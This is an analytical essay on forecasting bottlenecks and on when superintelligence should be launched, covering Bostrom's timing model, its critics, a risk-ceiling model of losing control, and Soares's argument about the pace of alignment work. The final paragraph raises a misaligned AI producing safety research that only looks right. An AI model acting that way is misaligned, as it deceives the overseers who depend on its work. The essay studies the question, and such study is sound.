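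The predicted shortage of training data followed a similar course. In 2022 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that developers would probably use up the world's high-quality text before 2026, which might slow progress. In 2024, after revising their estimate of how much text was usable, they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. Meanwhile, companies began to train models on text written by other models and on problems whose answers a computer can check, and progress sped up. Human-written text may be running short, but so far this hasn't determined how fast AI improves.

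The claims about electricity have held up better. In November 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that power shortages would restrict 40% of AI data centers by 2027. The deadline hasn't passed, but companies are already waiting years for turbines and grid connections. The world's AI computing capacity has still been doubling about every seven months. A shortage can delay many projects while total capacity keeps growing quickly.

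Other claims about bottlenecks proved completely right. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned that if chip makers kept raising processor speeds in the usual way, chips would run as hot as a nuclear reactor by about 2005. Desktop processors went from 1.5 to 3.8 gigahertz between 2001 and 2004, then took twenty years to reach about 6. Chip makers could not get around the heat limit on a single processor, so they put many processors on one chip instead. Neural networks happened to run very well on such chips, so the heat limit did little to slow the technology that people now worry about.

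Skeptics were also right about driverless taxis. In 2017 General Motors said it would launch a service in 2019. Skeptics such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected rare and confusing traffic situations to take much longer to solve. Waymo did not open its service to everyone in San Francisco until 2024, and General Motors abandoned its own service that year. Engineers had no easy substitute for years of driving, and a company could lose its permit after one bad accident, as General Motors' subsidiary did in 2023.

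FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*'s forecasts, expected the scenario's events to happen much later than the scenario predicted, partly because real-world experiments take weeks, months or years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later raised that figure to about 75%. FutureSearch was therefore right that progress would be slower than predicted, but the gap has been smaller than "much later" suggests. If METR's figures are correct, AI's contribution to research is now five months ahead of the scenario.

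Forecasts that ignore bottlenecks have a worse record over long periods. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, which was three weeks ago. Population growth began to slow within a decade of their paper, as families chose to have fewer children.

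Recent forecasts have mostly erred the other way, underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Professional forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives another example. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best model would manage software tasks that take a person 24 hours. A model released within weeks already managed tasks of about 12 hours, though the margin of error was huge.

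These cases are a biased sample, because people remember the most embarrassing predictions. Still, in the failures, the forecaster had usually measured the shortage correctly but underestimated how quickly people would find a substitute. The claims that held up involved a physical limit or a real-world safety requirement that developers couldn't replace.

### Testing a bottleneck claim

Anyone who uses a bottleneck to predict a date should say how long the step would take if people tried as hard as they could. Past durations are often a poor guide, because most projects wait for money, permission or attention. Vaccines usually took five to ten years to develop, but Covid-19 vaccines took eleven months because companies and governments hurried. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the step from automated AI research to AI with expertise in every field. If companies spent tens of billions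 of dollars on collecting examples of good legal, medical and managerial work, that step might take one year or ten.

A forecaster also has to account for substitutes. Showing that the obvious route is closed, as Hendrycks and his colleagues did for larger models, isn't enough. A forecaster who expects a shortage of data to last should explain why simulated data, better learning from each example, or records of AI systems at work won't relieve it. Forecasters can sometimes give such an explanation. Long drug trials, for example, are such a convincing bottleneck because regulators can't yet learn from a simulation what a new drug does to people over ten years.

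Finally, there should be evidence that the step is holding up progress now, or will be when it matters. Complaints about a shortage are weak evidence, since almost everyone wants more of everything. OpenAI's question to its researchers was a good one because it is more informative to learn what people would give up to relieve the shortage. The randomized experiment that Cunningham and colleagues suggest would provide even better evidence. At Anthropic, it could show how much of the recent acceleration came from chips.

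## When removing a bottleneck brings a good outcome sooner

Someone who wants a cure for aging sooner has to decide which step to fund. Suppose the cure needs a drug and a reliable way to measure aging, so that a trial can show within a few years whether the drug works. Researchers need 10 years to find the drug and 3 to run the trial. Meanwhile, another group needs 15 years to develop the measure, and can then immediately apply it to blood samples stored from the trial. The cure arrives after max(10 + 3, 15) = 15 years.

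| What a donor pays for | Trial finished | Measure ready | Cure arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 13 | Year 15 | Year 15 |
| Finding the drug 5 years sooner | Year 8 | Year 15 | Year 15 |
| Developing the measure 5 years sooner | Year 13 | Year 10 | Year 13 |
| Both | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 10 |

Together the two projects save five years, but a donor who judges them one at a time will decide that the measure saves two years and the drug project saves none. The drug search has slack now, but it will become the bottleneck as soon as somebody speeds up the measure. So a donor who expects others to pay for the measure should pay for the drug project.

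Speeding up a step can be valuable even if it has only a small chance of being the bottleneck. About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). If a cure for aging would prevent half of those deaths, about 85,000 more people die for each day it is delayed. A project that saves a month on a step with a one-in-four chance of finishing last brings the cure forward by about a week on average, which would save roughly 600,000 people. Slow distribution doesn't change that figure, provided the whole schedule moves forward by a week.

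### Intelligence as the general bottleneck

A donor could avoid choosing between cures if a single step were holding all of them up. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that intelligence is such a step. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. It would do research better than any scientist, and possibly better than all of them together, so it might be the last invention people need to make. Bostrom expected it to quickly develop any technology we can now foresee, including molecular manufacturing and the elimination of aging and disease. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has described a similar plan to solve intelligence first and then apply it to the other problems.

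This plan works only if AI arrives soon enough, and speeds up later research enough, to solve the problem sooner than working on it directly would. Suppose a cure for aging is 40 years of ordinary research away, and AI will arrive in 10 years and make research 10 times as fast. If scientists keep working on the cure until then, they have 30 years of work left when AI arrives, and they finish it in 3, in year 13. If they all drop the cure and help build AI a year sooner, they have 40 years of work left in year 9, and also finish in year 13. Dropping ordinary research therefore brings the cure sooner only if it brings AI forward by more than a year, or by more than about five weeks if AI makes research 100 times as fast.

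The answer changes for steps that AI can't speed up, such as long drug trials. Suppose the cure also requires a study that follows the same people for 20 years. If scientists start it now, they will have the results in year 20, but if they wait for AI to arrive in year 10, they won't have them until year 30. Someone who believes in Hassabis's plan should therefore start the slow studies now and leave the thinking until AI arrives.

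Intelligence also has to be the bottleneck. Malaria still kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, although doctors have good drugs for it. A superintelligence might find a better vaccine or a cheaper way to distribute the drugs, but much of the problem is money and government.

Finally, the AI has to share people's goals, or at least act on them. Bostrom thought this was crucial because a team that made a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals might create one that turned the Earth into paperclip factories. He still concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimize the overall risk.

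Bostrom argued for developing superintelligence before molecular nanotechnology because nanotechnology could also destroy humanity if people used it in war, and a friendly superintelligence could protect us from it. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 20% risk. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20%, because a friendly superintelligence would then protect us from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. But if safety researchers use the extra time to halve the risk from superintelligence, the total falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, and it is slightly better to wait. So the argument depends on how much safer AI gets during the wait, which Bostrom's paper doesn't estimate.

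### When everything comes sooner

Removing a bottleneck that holds up every field would bring every development forward, including the ones people fear. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that general progress of this kind matters much less in the long run than most people think.

He accepts that progress is good for people living in the next five hundred years. But progress can't continue forever. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years would become about 10⁸⁶ times as large, and the Milky Way contains only around 10⁶⁸ atoms. At some point people will have discovered nearly everything useful, and those who live long afterwards will be about equally well off whether their ancestors made those discoveries in one century or the next.

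Christiano imagines somebody magically replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People would have had a much better nineteenth century, but everything after that would have happened as before, only a hundred years earlier, including dangerous developments such as the first nuclear weapons, which would have appeared in the 1840s. Christiano thinks almost all the problems that could permanently change humanity's future are ones we create ourselves. If so, faster progress brings those problems forward at nearly the same rate as it improves our ability to cope with them.

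The order in which technologies arrive could make a lasting difference. If people learn to make vaccines quickly before anyone can engineer a deadly virus, they are safer than if the virus comes first, regardless of when each arrives. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) describes this kind of development as slowing dangerous technologies while accelerating those that make people safer, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Christiano considers this kind of progress about ten times as important as progress in general. He thought understanding how AI would develop was probably more important than making it arrive sooner.

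However, the timing of some dangers, such as asteroid impacts, doesn't depend on how advanced humanity is. One of Christiano's readers argued that even a 0.01% chance of such a disaster each year adds up to about 10% over a thousand years, so humanity should hurry to become able to survive one.

Christiano replied that bringing all progress forward by a year removes only one of those thousand years of exposure, so it reduces the total risk by about 0.01 percentage points, however long the dangerous period lasts. He thought the true annual risk was lower than that. Anyone worried about asteroids and volcanoes could also work on them directly. By his estimate, reducing the coming year's natural risk by 1% is worth about as much as speeding up all progress by 1% for a year, and it would surely cost far less. I find this reply convincing for natural disasters.

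The reader's better objection was that people know how to speed up progress but have few examples of deliberately improving its direction. Christiano answered that people have improved institutions and decision-making before and could do it again. Neither offered much evidence. But anyone who can identify a bottleneck that holds up only one technology has at least a practical way to change the order in which technologies arrive, because working on that bottleneck won't speed up the others.

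### Delay and future generations

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) reached a conclusion much like Christiano's from a calculation that at first seems to favor speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives. With simulated minds in place of biological people, the number would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

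But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically affect lasts for years or decades. Suppose humanity's descendants could use these galaxies for a billion years. Then a one-percentage-point better chance of ever settling them is worth as much as arriving 10 million years sooner. By the same arithmetic, bringing advanced AI forward by a year is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of extinction by less than one in a billion. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out that writers who use Bostrom's phrase now usually mean the loss from never expanding into space, or from doing it badly, rather than from doing it late.

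This reasoning counts possible future lives as much as present ones. Bostrom noted in the same paper that someone who cares only about people who exist, or who will exist anyway, should put much more emphasis on speed. For such a person, the people alive today must survive to enjoy the benefits, not just humanity as a whole.

### A model of when to launch

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* works out what follows if only existing people count. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, as opposed to never, therefore raises life expectancy if

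(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%.

A more realistic model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. In this model the best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln(p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

Here p is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk, about 0.105 for a reduction of 10% a year. The death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now.

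To see the reasoning behind the formula, suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth every year. Waiting another year makes a catastrophe about 2 percentage points less likely. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so about 2% of people die because of the delay. These two effects roughly cancel out. At a risk of 50%, waiting a year makes a catastrophe 5 points less likely and only 1.25% of people die because of the delay, so people should wait.

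| Yearly reduction in risk | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Risk below which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The values in the last column follow from the formula and don't depend on the initial risk. They imply that slow safety research is a reason to accept more danger. If research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, waiting loses more lives than it saves, even when a launch is more likely than not to kill everyone.

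Bostrom also considers safety research that speeds up once the system exists, because researchers could then study it and use its abilities in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for a year, and slowly after that. The best pause is 1.3 years whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%, which is long enough to cut the risk roughly in half. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to the technology quickly and then pausing before using it widely. In terms of the delay test, the finished system is a prerequisite for the most productive safety research, so delaying the system would delay that research too.

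He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. For example, if companies stopped training models while chips and algorithms kept improving, an overhang would build up, and progress might be explosive when the pause ended.

### Objections to the model

The model assumes that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives, although Bostrom says that near-superintelligent systems would have to wait for clinical trials. If the cure always takes the same time after launch, this assumption has only a small effect on the result. A 20-year gap between launch and cure would lengthen the eight-month wait to only about ten months, because a later launch would still delay the cure.

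Suppose a treatment for aging needs a 20-year study that is already under way, and superintelligence could not produce the treatment without the results. Delaying superintelligence by up to 20 years would then lose no lives that the cure could have saved. If the risk from superintelligence started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, it would fall to 2.4% by the time the study finished. So Bostrom's case for haste depends on superintelligence being the bottleneck for curing aging. He accepts that a treatment developed without superintelligence would make much longer waits worthwhile.

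Another problem is that the model uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. This gives the right life expectancy, but the actual toll of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Most people are young, and in the model they die too early. Over a 9.4-year wait, a fifth of people die in the model, when the real figure would be about 8%. Using realistic death rates and accounting for aging lengthens the eight-month wait to roughly ten years. That makes the model much less favorable to a quick launch, even for someone who agrees with its ethics.

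Most critics have attacked the ethics. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations and most of what living people want, since many people care about what happens after they die. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also accuses Bostrom of giving himself deniability by publishing what amounts to an argument for acceleration while saying it recommends no particular policy.

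A reader made a similar criticism in the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse an ethics that considers only existing people, but thinks this perspective may be one part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth working out separately. Another reader replied that the same analysis would have told every earlier generation to bet everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago as a result.

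Bostrom's answer is a fair defense of writing the paper, but not of using it to decide when to launch. He says in a footnote that we can read the risk as the expected fraction of people who would die. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of the population and give the rest 1,400 years of life each would pass his first test, though hardly anyone would agree to it.

The best wait also depends heavily on the moral assumption in the formula. Suppose we care about humanity's whole future, and replace the 2.5% death rate with a 0.01% yearly risk of extinction, the upper limit of Christiano's estimate for natural disasters. If a successful launch would end that risk, the best wait is about 50 years instead of eight months, with the same initial danger and rate of safety progress. Adding risks from war or engineered diseases would shorten the wait. People who agree on every technical question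 about AI can therefore still disagree by decades about when it should arrive.

### Safety research as the slow step

All of these waiting times depend on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that must keep the monthly risk of losing control of its AI below a ceiling and finish no more than a year late. In the main scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

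The most advanced model would exceed the ceiling 57-fold, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company uses all its computing power for this, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months for everything. If safety research were half as productive, the halvings alone would take 34 months, so the company would have to break one of its promises. If research is just productive enough for the company to keep its promises, it can start by doing only safety research and then develop its models at the usual pace, which leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe.

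More chips would not shorten those 17 months, because in Gan's equations the pace of safety research depends on the share of computing power it gets, not on the amount. This is a modeling choice, but some safety researchers believe their work does need time more than resources.

Nate Soares made the best-known argument for this in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Suppose it takes 1,000 person-years of research to align an advanced AI, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Of these, 900 divide easily into five-year pieces, so 180 people could do them in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, because every step needs the result of the one before. If advanced AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Anyone who brings it two years closer leaves too little time for the four problems, even if they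 also complete all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

Soares thinks many people can study the behavior of existing models at once, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is hard to divide among researchers. He compares this conceptual work to developing general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have done without years of concentrated work. Sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation of researchers, trained on a flawed theory, to see what is wrong with it.

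Soares was arguing against the common claim that work that makes AI more capable is justified because it helps safety research even more. Bostrom's advice to get to the technology quickly relies on the same defense, since both assume that researchers will learn fastest when they have a real system to study. Soares expects disaster to follow within a handful of years at most once they have one. Researchers could do the divisible work in that time, but they could not solve a problem that takes 25 years.

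The argument is valid, but the 25 years are an illustration, and nobody knows whether alignment contains problems like that. One reader replied that engineering is much easier to divide than mathematics, citing rapid technological progress in wartime. Another answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve. According to answers to the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, Yudkowsky has said that safety research is harder to divide than other AI research, while Christiano seems to disagree.

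A third reader asked whether building AI also involves long sequential problems. If it does, researchers who do only the divisible part of that work aren't bringing AI closer, and Soares has no reason to object to them. His argument applies to people who shorten the critical path to advanced AI, and it isn't obvious who they are.

Automated researchers could change the calculation, because 25 years of sequential thought takes six months at 50 times human speed. Extra copies would help less because, as Epoch AI argued, they are useful only to the extent that the work can be done in parallel. But the same AI would also speed up work on more capable AI. Suppose that, at human speed, alignment needs five more years and superintelligence needs three. If AI makes both go ten times as fast, alignment takes six months and superintelligence takes less than four months, so alignment still comes too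 late.

However, the pause needed to fix this would be much shorter. At human speed, developers would have to stop work on superintelligence for two years to let alignment catch up, but only for about two and a half months if research went ten times as fast. A single company with a small lead might manage that without an international treaty. Developers could get the same result by assigning their automated researchers to safety first.

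Developers would have to trust the AI systems doing the safety research. A person can check a computer-verified proof without trusting whoever wrote it, but nobody has a similar way to check that an AI system is safe, and a misaligned one might produce research that only looks right. One of Soares's readers suggested that developers gradually align more capable systems, starting with one slightly more capable than those they already understand, using each to help align the next, and never building anything more powerful than they know how to align. This could replace one 25-year problem with many short ones. It works only if the safety work for each new system is done before the system arrives, so developers would have to be willing to hold back a finished model whenever that work was late.
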